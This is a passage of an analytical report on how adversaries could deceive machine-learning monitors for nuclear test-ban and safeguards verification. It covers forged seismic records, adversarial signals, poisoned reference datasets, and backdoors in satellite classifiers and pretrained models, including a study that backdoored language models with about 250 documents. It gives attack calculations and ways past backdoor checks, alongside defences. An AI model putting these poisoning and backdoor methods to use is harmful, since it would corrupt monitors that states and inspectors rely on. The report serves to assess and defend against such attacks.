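An explosion pushes the rock outward in all directions, which makes strong P waves and weak S waves. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which makes strong S waves. The ratio of P to S amplitude is therefore usually higher for explosions.

Seismologists also compare two magnitudes, one from the body waves that cross the Earth's interior and one from the slower surface waves that travel along its crust. An explosion tends to have a lower surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude. Depth also helps distinguish the two, because nobody can bury a bomb 30 km down. The direction of the first movement helps too, because an explosion pushes the ground towards every station, while an earthquake pushes it towards some and pulls it away from others.

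Kong, Wang and colleagues note in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (2022) that several tests for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes work well for events above about magnitude 3.5. For smaller events recorded within 250 km, researchers average the high-frequency P/S ratio over many stations. They can also calculate one magnitude from the peak of the shaking and another from its duration, then subtract the second from the first, which helps separate shallow events from deep ones.

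The rules matter to a forger because the evidence for an explosion is partly the absence of certain signals. A forged record with only a P wave already has the high P/S ratio of an explosion, whereas a state that wants its test to look like an earthquake has to add an S wave.

Neural networks supplement these tests. Kong and colleagues cite one from 1990 that separated earthquakes from nuclear tests in Nevada with 97% accuracy. Their own network has two branches, one that reduces 50 seconds of ground motion in three directions to 128 numbers and another that takes the P/S ratio. A final layer combines the two branches into a probability that the event was an explosion.

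The network was trained on records of 90 chemical explosions and roughly 300 earthquakes from four regions of the United States. Its performance was measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen explosion higher than a randomly chosen earthquake. When training and test records came from the same regions, the network reached 0.99 with or without the P/S branch, and the P/S ratio alone reached 0.872. When the test records came from a region not used in training, the network without the branch did much worse, while the P/S ratio did only slightly worse. The network with the branch did best in every region.

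The result in new regions is more relevant to a treaty monitor, because the next suspicious event may well be somewhere without a history of tests. The 0.99 may be too high even for familiar regions, since randomly dividing the records can put recordings of one explosion in both the training and the test set. Kong and colleagues warn that a network may learn where or when explosions tend to happen instead of what their signals look like.

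In *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification*, Kassa and Dugda (2025) sorted 460 events, including 160 nuclear explosions, into seven types. Their random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, correctly classified 129 of the 138 test events (93.5%). But their data consist of catalogue entries, not waveforms, and each entry includes the event's latitude, longitude and date. A model could do very well by learning where and when the United States used to test, and it might then report an explosion when an ordinary earthquake strikes the same area.

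Barama (2025) notes in *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning* that data on explosions are limited. The explosions used by Kong and colleagues had magnitudes between 0.6 and 2.3, much smaller than most nuclear tests, and the test-ban network usually records events from much farther away than 250 km.

### The Pacific Northwest study and its labels

Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, tested classifiers that label seismic records as earthquakes, explosions, surface events (such as rockfalls or avalanches) or noise. Their data came from a network of over 600 stations in Washington and Oregon, where most explosions are quarry blasts. On a test set with equal numbers of each type, the best neural networks classified 92% to 94% of the records correctly.

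They then tested their preferred model on records held back from training, in the same proportions as in the catalogue. It correctly classified 80% of individual explosion recordings, and 84% of explosions when the recordings from each event were combined. For earthquakes, the figures were 84% and 87%.

Despite these averages, the model raised many false alarms. The held-back records covered 33,719 earthquakes and 3,490 explosions. The model misclassified 4,528 of the earthquakes, and Kharita and colleagues report that it labelled most of those as explosions. By the catalogue's labels, it therefore mistook at least 2,265 earthquakes for explosions and correctly identified about 2,930 explosions. At most 56% of the seismic events it called explosions were explosions, even though nobody was trying to deceive it.

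Requiring agreement between stations removes many of the worst errors. The model was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer for 1,652 earthquakes, but it made such errors at more than two stations for only 288 of them. Part of that drop occurs because the average earthquake in the set had only about three recordings.

Some of the errors were in the catalogue's labels. Kharita and colleagues sent the most confident disagreements with the catalogue to analysts at the regional network. Six analysts reviewed 17 events labelled as explosions and unanimously judged five to be earthquakes and four to be explosions. For the other eight, they were not unanimous or saw something else, such as deep volcanic tremors. Three senior analysts reviewed up to 50 events labelled as earthquakes and agreed that nine were explosions.

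From this audit the study estimates the share of wrong labels:

| Label in the catalogue | Share possibly wrong |
|---|---|
| Surface event | 1.5% to 8.4% |
| Explosion | 0.3% to 6% |
| Earthquake | 0.2% to 5% |

The often-quoted figure of about 8% is the top of the range for surface events, not for explosions. Counting every confident disagreement as a wrong label gives a similar figure (65 of 769 surface events, or 8.5%), so the 8% looks more like an upper limit on the errors this method can find than an estimate. The method can't find errors that the model learned from its training labels and repeats.

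Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets*, used two neural networks to check eight widely used collections of earthquake records and found that the collections' error rates averaged 3.9%. Their figures give a rate of about 5.5% when all the examples are pooled, because three of the largest collections have the most errors. Nearly all the errors they counted are unlabelled earthquakes, which would train a detector to miss real events. They also found labels for earthquakes that are absent from the record, which would train a detector to report events that did not happen, but they had no reliable way to count these. Any false labels added deliberately would be mixed in with the existing ones.

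Adding context can also reduce errors, but it can create a new weakness. Kharita and colleagues included the hour of the day in their random forest, and it was one of the most useful features because quarries blast during working hours. Such a model would be more likely to classify an earthquake as an explosion at noon than at midnight.

### Published attacks on waveform classifiers

Researchers have published very little about deliberately fooling seismic software. *Towards robust, reliable earthquake detection with deep neural networks*, the abstract of a 2020 conference talk, describes using adversarial techniques to expose weaknesses in published earthquake detectors. The abstract gives no success rates, and the attack presumably altered recordings rather than shaking the ground. According to *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), researchers have paid comparatively little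 attention even to how well detectors work with missing channels and extra noise.

No published attack appears to make a phase picker (a program that times the arrival of P and S waves), an event classifier or the test-ban software report an explosion that did not happen.

A neural network probably won't resist an attacker who can edit its input. The model Kharita and colleagues prefer takes a spectrogram as input, a picture of how a signal's strength at each frequency changes over time, so it is an image classifier. Its input contains about 14,700 numbers, more than the 10,000 pixels in the earlier linear example. The trained models are publicly available.

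The closest study of a physical attack is about sound in water. In Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, a submarine tries to pass an underwater microphone that feeds spectrograms to a neural network. A second sound source emits an interfering signal, and the attacker chooses that signal so that the network reports no submarine. The sound reaches the microphone only after crossing the water, so the optimisation includes the wave equation:

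∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + q

Here u is the sound pressure, c is the speed of sound and q is the sound that the two sources emit. A computer would normally have to solve this equation again for every signal it tries. Because the equation is linear, the pressure at the microphone is a fixed transformation of the emitted signals, so Bassett and colleagues calculate that transformation once and reuse it.

In simulation, the attack hid a target from several models with almost imperceptible changes to the spectrogram. It used full knowledge of the network and assumed open water with no reflections from the seabed or surface. The same method could in principle search for a signal that makes the network report a submarine that isn't there, but the simulation had only one microphone.

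### A false event has to cross the Earth

With more than one sensor, the linear physics that made the submarine attack easy to calculate starts to restrict the attacker. Consider a single source that shakes the ground with a signal whose strength at frequency ω is F(ω). At station k it adds

Δₖ(ω) = Hₖ(ω) × F(ω)

where Hₖ describes how the rock between the source and that station delays, weakens and distorts the wave. Dividing the expression for station 1 by the one for station 2 gives

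Δ₁(ω) / Δ₂(ω) = H₁(ω) / H₂(ω)

The relation between what two stations record depends only on the Earth and the source's location, not on the attacker's signal F. An attacker can choose a disturbance that fools the classifier at one station, but that choice also determines the disturbance at every other station, which will probably not fool the classifier there.

The arrival times also locate the source, so shaking the ground in one country can't make the network report an event in another unless the stations are few or the timing errors are large. This makes it much harder to frame a state with seismic records than with radar images, which a transmitter outside the state might be able to corrupt.

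The source must also be very powerful. By a standard formula, a magnitude 4 earthquake radiates about 63 billion joules, most of it within seconds. A large power station takes about a minute to produce that much energy.

An attacker could get around the restriction by placing a small shaker beside each station and timing the shakers to imitate waves from a distant explosion. Each shaker would need little energy because the sensor is close. But many stations in the test-ban network are arrays of seismometers spread over several kilometres. The P wave from a distant explosion arrives steeply from below and crosses a 10 km array in about a second, while vibrations from a shaker travel along the surface at perhaps 3 km per second and take more than three seconds. The slower crossing shows that the source is nearby. The attacker would also have to reach stations in several countries without anyone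 noticing.

Relabelling a real earthquake as an explosion looks easier than inventing an event, because the arrivals are already consistent. The difficulty is the average over stations. Suppose the average of log₁₀(P/S) over ten stations has to rise by 0.4 before the software calls an event an explosion. An attacker who controls m of the N stations has to raise the value at each of them by

0.4 × N / m

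An attacker who alters the records from all ten stations has to raise the P/S ratio at each by a factor of 2.5. An attacker who alters only two has to raise each by a factor of 100 (2.0 on the logarithmic scale), which would make them stand out from the other eight. A monitor that used the median instead of the average would ignore these two outliers. The attacker also can't predict the earthquake, so a physical disturbance would have to work on waves that nobody has yet seen.

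### Altering the recorded data

Someone who can edit the data files can forge a seismic record without producing any ground motion. The forged records must still be consistent between stations, which generative models do not automatically ensure. *SeismoGen* (2019) describes a network that produces realistic seismograms for a particular station, but according to the paper's discussion, the model does not account for moveout, the increase in arrival time with distance. A competent forger can easily correct for this using travel-time tables.

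Researchers also create composite records for legitimate reasons. *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?*, from the Seismological Society of America, describes a study in which a team added recorded explosion signals to earthquake records to see whether an earthquake could hide a test from detectors. Each composite contains an explosion that did not happen at that moment, so producing realistic waveforms is not the difficult part of a forgery. A copied signal leaves a trace, however, because it matches the original recording more closely than the signals of two separate explosions would match each other.

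The main defence is authentication. Stations in the test-ban network sign their data digitally, using a secret key to calculate a short code from each block of readings. The data centre checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one reading has been changed. To forge a signed record, an attacker would need the station's key, access to the sensor before the data is signed, or access to the data centre's files after the check. They would have to forge records from several stations, and people in Vienna and in the states that run the stations would still hold the originals.

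Many civil earthquake stations lack this protection. Bitdefender's *Hackers could cause fake earthquakes by exploiting vulnerable seismic equipment*, a security company's account of research by Samios and colleagues, lists unencrypted data, insecure protocols and weak user authentication. The researchers concluded that an intruder could alter data and cause false alarms in earthquake warning systems. Although their findings are not about the test-ban network, they matter to treaty monitoring, mainly because governments, universities and journalists also use civil stations and could announce a suspected test before analysts in Vienna have reviewed the network's data. That review should then expose the forgery, since a real explosion large enough to matter would also appear in the network's signed records.

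### Setting off a real explosion

A large chemical explosion meets every seismic condition. Its waves travel through the real Earth and reach every station at the right time, the stations sign the data correctly, and the P/S ratio is right because the event is an explosion. A classifier that reports an explosion is therefore correct. The error occurs only if someone concludes that the explosion was nuclear, which can't be determined from the waves alone.

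The amount of explosive needed makes a nuclear test hard to imitate. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, so imitating a one-kiloton test, which would register at roughly magnitude 4 in hard rock, would take about fifty lorry-loads buried in one place and fired together. A rival could hardly do this on another state's territory, but the monitored state could, and large mines sometimes fire big charges anyway. The treaty asks states to give voluntary notice of single chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and giving notice would make the imitation less convincing.

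A nuclear explosion, unlike a chemical one, creates radioactive isotopes, some of which may leak into the air. The Seismological Society of America's article lists these among the confirming evidence that monitors look for. Their absence is weaker evidence, because a well-buried test may leak nothing. That leaves on-site inspection, for which the CTBTO planned its third large exercise in October and November 2026, after exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to the release carried by Scoop. Until the treaty is in force, a state accused because of a chemical explosion can't use a treaty inspection to clear its name and would have to invite foreign experts itself.

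### Sound in water and air, and radioactive particles

The test-ban network also monitors the ocean for explosions. Sound travels so efficiently through deep water that the network needs only about a dozen hydroacoustic stations, and a station can detect a modest underwater charge thousands of kilometres away. Both facts make a false event easier to cause at sea than on land. But the hydrophones are in groups, and the differences in arrival time within a group give the direction of the sound. A single loudspeaker like the one Bassett and colleagues simulated would have to produce a deceptive signal at every hydrophone in a group, and the arrival times would reveal its direction. A real charge would produce a real explosion signal at every hydrophone, but would reveal its position.

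Infrasound stations record air pressure waves whose frequency is too low for people to hear. Ocean waves and surf already cause accidental detections, which the software sometimes builds into events. Volcanoes and meteors are genuine sources that analysts must recognise. Each station is an array, so a nearby source is recognisable in the same way as a ground shaker. A large chemical explosion at the surface would produce convincing infrasound, but it would also leave a crater that a satellite could photograph.

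Radionuclide stations are the least exposed to adversarial examples because a physical forgery requires real radioactive material, released where the wind will carry it to a station at a plausible time. The stations filter air or separate xenon from it, then identify isotopes by their radiation. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes already emit xenon, so the source of a detection can be ambiguous, though the proportions of different isotopes often help distinguish these plants from a bomb. An operator of such a plant could time a release to follow a chemical explosion, and the combination would be harder to dismiss than either event alone. Laboratories can measure a suspicious filter again, which exposes a forged data file but not a release of real material.

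## Poisoned reference data

An attacker who targets a finished classifier has to alter every image or scene it will classify. Poisoning the reference dataset changes what the classifier counts as a violation, so an accurate, unaltered photograph of a lawful site can trigger a false alarm. A rival can do this without going near the site, whereas the main obstacle to using printed patterns and decoys was getting access to it.

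*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from traditional poisoning, which makes a model unreliable in general. Traditional poisoning doesn't require false labels, since a badly skewed selection of accurately labelled examples can do the same damage and is much harder to object to.

### How added examples move the boundary

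Suppose a monitor reduces each image of a site to a single number, such as a measure of heavy-lorry traffic. In its reference dataset, lawful examples average 0 and violations average 10, and the classifier sets its boundary halfway between them, at 5. A neighbouring state has a busy but lawful depot that scores 4.5, so the monitor does not flag it.

An attacker who wants to frame that state slips k ordinary sites, each scoring 2, into the dataset with the label "violation". If the dataset holds n genuine violations, the average of everything with that label becomes

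(10n + 2k) / (n + k)

The boundary drops below 4.5 once this average drops below 9, which requires k to exceed n/7. The attacker needs 8 false examples if there are 50 genuine violations, and 715 if there are 5,000.

The shift would barely change the monitor's overall accuracy, because after eight additions the boundary is at 4.45, still far from a typical lawful site near 0. For the same reason, the attack works only on borderline sites. To flag a site that scores 2, the attacker would need 151 false examples, three times the number of genuine ones, and anyone who opened the dataset would see that something was wrong.

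An attacker can also move the boundary without using false labels. If the added examples are real but minor violations, each scoring 6, the same calculation shows that the attacker needs 17 additions against 50 genuine violations and 1,667 against 5,000. A government could collect such cases from around the world and publish them with accurate captions. Every label would pass an audit, but the dataset would overstate how often modest traffic means a violation. Eggers and Sample (2020), in *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, a report for US nuclear security officials, warn about the accidental version, in which over- or under-sampling makes a model inaccurate.

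Some monitors, like the isolation forest that Shoman and colleagues tested on plant data, learn only from normal operation. A plant's operator could run it unusually steadily while the monitor collects its examples. Routine fluctuations would later look like outliers, even though every reading in the dataset was accurate. This would suit a state that wants to discredit the monitor, but a rival couldn't do it because it doesn't run the plant.

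The averages may overstate how many examples an attacker needs, because a neural network can adjust its decision boundary to fit just a few of them. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues studied a common arrangement in which a small classifier sits on top of a fixed pretrained model. They took a picture from the category they wanted the classifier to report and altered it slightly, until the pretrained model's representation of it nearly matched that of a chosen picture from another category. The altered picture still looked like its labeled category. After training on it, the classifier put the chosen picture in the wrong category.

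One added picture was enough in that arrangement, but it took about fifty when the whole network was retrained. In treaty monitoring, a correctly labelled photograph of a real missile launcher, altered imperceptibly, could make a system falsely flag one particular lawful site. But the attacker has to know the pretrained model and match a picture that the satellite hasn't taken yet. Euratom's video tool uses a similar arrangement, but its labelled frames come from the plant's own cameras, so an outsider has no obvious way to add one.

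A backdoor needs a second measurement in the example. Let b be 1 if an image contains the trigger, say a particular marking on a roof, and 0 if it does not, and let the classifier learn a weight w for it:

score = x + w × b

Here x is the traffic measure, and the boundary stays at 5. The attacker adds lawful sites with x = 0 and the trigger present, and labels them "violation". Only a w above 5 fits those examples, and no genuine example conflicts with it, because none contains the trigger. The depot at 4.5 stays below the boundary until somebody paints the marking on its roof, and the model also classifies an empty yard with the marking as a violation.

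### Why violations are rare in reference data

Photographs of violations are rare because few states commit violations and those that do hide them. Even lawful equipment is hard to photograph. Rutkowski, Gastelum and colleagues explain in *Safeguards-Informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset* that safeguards images are scarce because the technologies are sensitive and not widely available, that staging scenes is costly and limited in scope, and that expert labelling is slow, expensive and error-prone. They planned a dataset of one million real and computer-generated images of two types of uranium container.

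In the boundary example, only the number of examples labelled "violation" matters to the attacker. If the dataset also held 100,000 lawful images, the eight false examples would make up 0.008% of it.

Synthetic examples make the violation class larger and so harder to shift with poisoned data, but whoever designs them decides what a violation looks like. *The Power of Priors* (Shoman and Honnold, 2022) showed how much that choice matters. Shoman and Honnold simulated a centrifuge enrichment plant, trained a classifier on readings that an enrichment monitor could collect, and tested it on normal operation and three ways of losing material. Scenario 1 was the easiest to detect and scenario 3 the hardest. The scores are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of losses the classifier finds.

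| Losses in the training data | Normal operation | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Large, the same everywhere | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Small, the same everywhere | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Small, random | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

A classifier trained only on scenario 1 missed the other two almost completely. Training it on artificial losses that matched no real scenario helped. But the small losses needed to catch scenario 3 lowered its score on normal operation, which suggests that it reported losses that had not happened. Nobody was attacking this system, but a contractor who wanted false alarms could choose small, random losses for the training data and defend the choice as a precaution.

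Shoman and Honnold also gave the simulated plant slightly wrong normal readings, and the classifier's performance hardly changed because it relied little on those readings. A simulation that no one has tampered with can therefore be inaccurate in many ways without causing false alarms. The result is less reassuring when there is an attacker, who would falsify the readings the classifier does rely on.

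Generated satellite images could also poison reference data. *GeoCore-9B* (2026) presents a model that produces such images and recommends it for supplementing data on poorly covered regions, but warns that models of this kind can create "geographical deepfakes". A deepfake of a violation could end up in a reference dataset if it passed for a real photograph.

### Who supplies the examples

Public collections are the easiest source to corrupt. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an outsider could poison the largest ones. Many consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses, after the collection's makers have checked the originals.

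Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 40,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million, or 0.01%. They pointed out that someone could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, so that the copy would keep the edit even if volunteers soon removed it from the site. A monitor that copies its building labels from a volunteer-edited map on a predictable date would have the same weakness.

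The training examples that states supply by declaring their own sites could teach a monitor to overlook their violations, but are less useful for framing someone else. Information that one government supplies about another is more dangerous. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had obtained the documents in Italy and passed them to the agency. The agency's experts discovered the problem by examining the documents closely, but people seldom examine individual pictures among thousands of training examples that carefully.

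Earthquake catalogues supply the labels for seismic classifiers. Many, such as the Pacific Northwest catalogue, come from regional networks set up for other purposes and already contain accidental errors.

Outside companies may supply the whole model. *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Islam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a small agency that hires a company to train its model, then tests the model on images it has kept back. The agency rejects the model if it performs badly, but a backdoored model would pass.

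### Backdoors in satellite images

Gu and colleagues introduced backdoor attacks in *BadNets* (2017). They added a single bright pixel or a small pattern to pictures of handwritten digits and changed the labels, and the network learned to misread any digit with that mark. One such network had filters that responded specifically to the mark. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists several ways an attacker can plant a backdoor, including through outsourced data, outsourced training and pretrained models that the victim adapts.

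Brewer and colleagues ran the first backdoor experiments on satellite and aerial images, according to the survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022). They trained one model to classify land use and another to grade road quality, after putting a white square of 25 by 25 pixels in the corner of some training images and giving those images a label of their choice. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending mainly on the categories involved and what the images normally contained. Their research group at William & Mary, an American university, still states on its page about geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project* that relatively little is known about how vulnerable models trained on satellite images are.

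In this result, the attack makes the model assign a chosen label as well as miss the correct one. Each pixel in the UC Merced land-use collection covers 0.3 metres, so the square would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground. That is much smaller than the 48-metre pattern the RAND trial would have needed under a satellite, and it could be an ordinary white roof. But a monitor with such a backdoor might also raise alarms over unrelated white roofs, and a cluster of these false alarms would lead its operators to the cause.

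Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, tried to make the trigger invisible. A wavelet transform splits a picture into a blurred version and layers of fine detail. They mixed 40% of another picture's blurred version into the blurred version of each poisoned image and kept the original detail, so the result looked nearly unchanged. They poisoned 30% of the training images in each test. The table gives their results for ResNet18, a common network, on UC Merced, which has 21 categories, and on AID, which has 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 categories.

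| Attack | UC Merced: clean images classified correctly | UC Merced: triggered images misclassified | AID: clean images classified correctly | AID: triggered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| BadNets | 86.7% | 42.4% | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| Brewer and colleagues' white square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| Wavelet method | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

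The wavelet method lowers the model's accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points or less, which a buyer would probably accept. The two visible triggers lowered it much more on UC Merced, where the training set had only 1,050 images. Monitors with small reference datasets may therefore notice a crude backdoor because their model's overall accuracy falls.

The last column counts any wrong answer as a success, even though Dräger and colleagues trained the model to move each triggered image to the next category on the list. If the categories are numbered in the alphabetical order shown in their paper, a triggered farm field should become "airplane" and a river "runway". Most of the successes are probably errors of this kind, which would include false aircraft detections, but the published rates don't separate them from other errors.

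Islam and colleagues did choose one label for every triggered image. They used EuroSat, a collection of 27,000 satellite images in 13 bands, or ranges of wavelength. They put a bright square in 10% of the training images from each category and labelled all of those images "river". The trained model was then supposed to classify any image with the square, such as one of a motorway, as a river. This is an appearing attack on the label of a whole image, and an equivalent attack on treaty monitoring would use the label "violation".

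Islam and colleagues report that eight published defences had difficulty with the backdoor, and that none could stop a version that put the square in only some of the bands. Both versions need access to the image file when the monitor is in use, not just during training, because the affected bands include one for detecting thin high cloud. Water vapour hides most of the ground in that band, so a painted roof would hardly register. The invisible trigger of Dräger and colleagues needs the same access because it covers the whole picture. As with digital perturbations, an attacker with that access could simply insert a forgery instead.

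### A backdoor that didn't take

The main test of a trigger that someone could physically place in the scene gave a poor result. Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, trained a model to decide whether a satellite image of Shanghai contained a building. They simulated an attacker who wants to hide buildings and can't change labels. The attacker's patch appeared only in training images without buildings, so that the model would associate it with empty ground. They then put the patch on roofs and measured how much accuracy the model lost.

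| Share of training data poisoned | Accuracy with the first type of patch, as a share of normal | Accuracy with the second type |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101% | 89% |
| 10% | 99% | 99% |
| 15% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | 96% |

They call the attack very weak, and even the 89% may be due to chance. More poison should strengthen a working patch, but the second patch lost nearly all its effect when the poisoned share rose from 1% to 10%.

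Lanier and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Their model was only 93% accurate, and earlier work suggests that poisoning works best against very accurate models. Their patch also varied between images, while most successful triggers stay the same. Finally, the model may not have needed the patch, since it could already recognise empty ground. A clean-label attacker who adds a patch to images of genuine violations in order to cause false alarms would face the same problem, because the model could recognise the violations without it.

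Newer methods try to get round this. *CBV* (2026) uses image-generating models to make correctly labelled backdoor examples to attack models that combine images and text. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's model and only publishes a dataset on a public repository. The paper reports no tests on satellite images.

The same study by Lanier and colleagues includes a rare result on false building detections, although it comes from altering images given to an already trained classifier. Before the attack, the classifier detected buildings in 2 of 10 empty images. After the fast gradient sign method, it detected them in 7 or 8 and still found at least 19 of the 20 real buildings. A stronger, repeated attack made it miss 17 of the 20 buildings and falsely detect one. These results, from 30 images, show only that both errors are possible.

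Poisoning can also cause a false alarm by making an object detector misplace a real object. *OOBA* describes a backdoor that makes a detector for aerial images report objects in the wrong place. If a treaty banned tanks within 10 km of a border, such a detector could report a tank just outside that zone as inside it.

### Pretrained models as a source of poison

Much current work on satellite images starts from a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes one common way to build these models. Developers hide parts of satellite images and train the model to reconstruct them from the visible parts. They then discard the component that does the reconstruction, and users add their own small classifiers, as in Euratom's video tool.

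Geospatial foundation models are pretrained without labels, so false labels can't corrupt that stage. An attacker can still plant a backdoor, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, and it would reach everyone who adapts the model. No one appears to have published a study of poisoning a geospatial foundation model, so the evidence comes from general image models.

*BadBone* (2026) targets visual prompt learning, in which a user adapts a pretrained model by learning a small addition to its input. The attack alters the pretrained model so that the backdoor carries over only to chosen later uses. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that most of the poisoned models passed six published checks as clean. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and ABS, cleared all six poisoned models. These tools look for abnormal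 responses to altered inputs, which the poisoned models don't produce until the user has adapted them.

The attacker has to guess what the victim will use the model for, which is a real obstacle in treaty monitoring. To cause false alarms at an enrichment plant, the backdoor would have to make a triggered image resemble whatever the inspectors later label as suspicious. An attacker could guess that uranium cylinders matter, but would find it harder to guess which doorway an inspector will ask about.

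Backdoors don't automatically carry over from one kind of model to another either. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) reports that an older attack method succeeded only about 5% of the time on models that outline objects in video. The paper's own attack assumes an attacker who can retrain the model with a purpose-built objective and publish it, which takes more access than adding pictures to a dataset. The models that radio monitors use to identify transmitters can be backdoored too, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Protocol-Agnostic and Data-Free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-Trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*.

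### A share of the data or a fixed number

In the boundary example, the attacker always needs one false example for every seven genuine violations, so a dataset a hundred times larger requires a hundred times as many false examples. The number needed for a backdoor should depend less on the size of the dataset, because the clean examples never contain the trigger and so don't contradict it.

In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested data poisoning on language models. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and tried to plant a backdoor by adding documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work reliably.

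Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can produce, and the researchers don't know whether the number stays constant for larger models or more complicated behaviour. They also studied text rather than images. In 2017, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face-recognition model with about 50 poisoned pictures. The researchers in the satellite experiments used far more, up to 30% of the training data, and did not look for the smallest number that works. If a small number is enough for satellite images, the 40,000 pictures that Carlini and colleagues could have controlled would be far more than needed, and enlarging the reference dataset would protect a monitor from shifted boundaries but not from backdoors.

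### Records, audits and joint curation

A provenance record states who took each image, when and with which satellite, who labelled it, and how the file reached the dataset. It usually includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a pixel. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash with every web address, so that users can reject a swapped picture. The record doesn't show whether the label was right. It is most useful after operators discover a dishonest supplier, because they can remove everything that supplier contributed and retrain the model. Retraining takes little computing for Euratom's small classifiers but a lot for a foundation model.

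Curators can also check satellite images independently, which many other kinds of data do not allow. A curator who receives a picture of an alleged violation can ask the satellite company for the original, or look for a picture of the same place taken by another company on the same day. For synthetic images, the inspectorate can ask for the code and generate the dataset itself.

Auditing the labels works well when many of them are false. If 8 of 58 "violation" examples are false, an analyst who rechecks 10 at random has an 80% chance of finding at least one false example. If 715 of 5,715 are false, rechecking 30 gives a 98% chance. A dataset with few violations is easier to poison, but an analyst can also check every violation example by hand in a few days.

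A label audit doesn't help when the labels are accurate but the selection of examples is skewed. To catch that, someone has to ask why the dataset suddenly contains so many minor violations.

A classifier can also limit the effect of false examples by using the median violation instead of the average. In the boundary example, if the genuine violations had a standard deviation of 1, eight false examples would move the median only from 10 to about 9.8, and the attacker would need about 35 to flag the depot.

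Checks for backdoors are less dependable. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to images of every kind, and it flags a possible backdoor if one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others. A monitor with only two labels gives it little to compare. Brewer and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse and another check, which looks for unusual groups in the model's internal responses, did not always work on satellite images. Islam and colleagues later found the same for a longer list of checks.

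Joint curation means that rival states agree on the reference dataset before the monitor uses it. If every example labeled a violation needs both sides' consent, neither can add a false one alone. But each side can also veto genuine examples that look like its own secret activities, so the rule reduces false alarms but increases missed violations. The states would also have to show each other their images. *Towards Privacy-preserved Pre-training of Remote Sensing Foundation Models with Federated Mutual-guidance Learning* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2025) addresses this privacy problem with a method that lets institutions train a shared model without pooling their images. The method's weakness for rival states is that none can inspect what the others trained on.

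### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A defence that Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020 accepts that some poisoned examples will get in. A fixed rule assigns each example to exactly one of many groups, say 250, and a separate model learns from each group. The 250 models then vote on every new image. A poisoned example reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from one answer to the other reduces the lead by two:

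poisoned examples tolerated ≈ lead / 2

Suppose 145 models vote "violation" and 105 vote "no violation", a lead of 40. Removing the influence of 19 poisoned examples would still leave a lead of at least 2, but removing the influence of 20 could produce a tie. The operator therefore knows that 19 or fewer poisoned examples can't have caused the alarm, whether they had wrong labels, skewed content or a trigger. The guarantee doesn't cover an adversarial pattern in the scene, which could fool all 250 models, and it doesn't show that the majority is right.

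Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half of their test images against about 500 added examples on handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from little data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the guarantee held against nine added examples.

Voting works less well when the reference dataset has few violations. If 50 genuine violations were split among 250 groups, at least 200 models would be trained without one. With ten groups, each would have about five violations, and a single false example scoring 2 would be enough to push a group's boundary below the depot's 4.5. The earlier eight false examples would land in at least six of the ten groups 59% of the time, and the vote would then still raise the false alarm. With 5,000 genuine violations in 100 groups, the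 guarantee could cover at most about 50 poisoned examples, while the boundary attack uses 715. Voting is therefore a better defense against attacks that need only a few examples, such as a small backdoor, and audits are better at finding hundreds of false labels.

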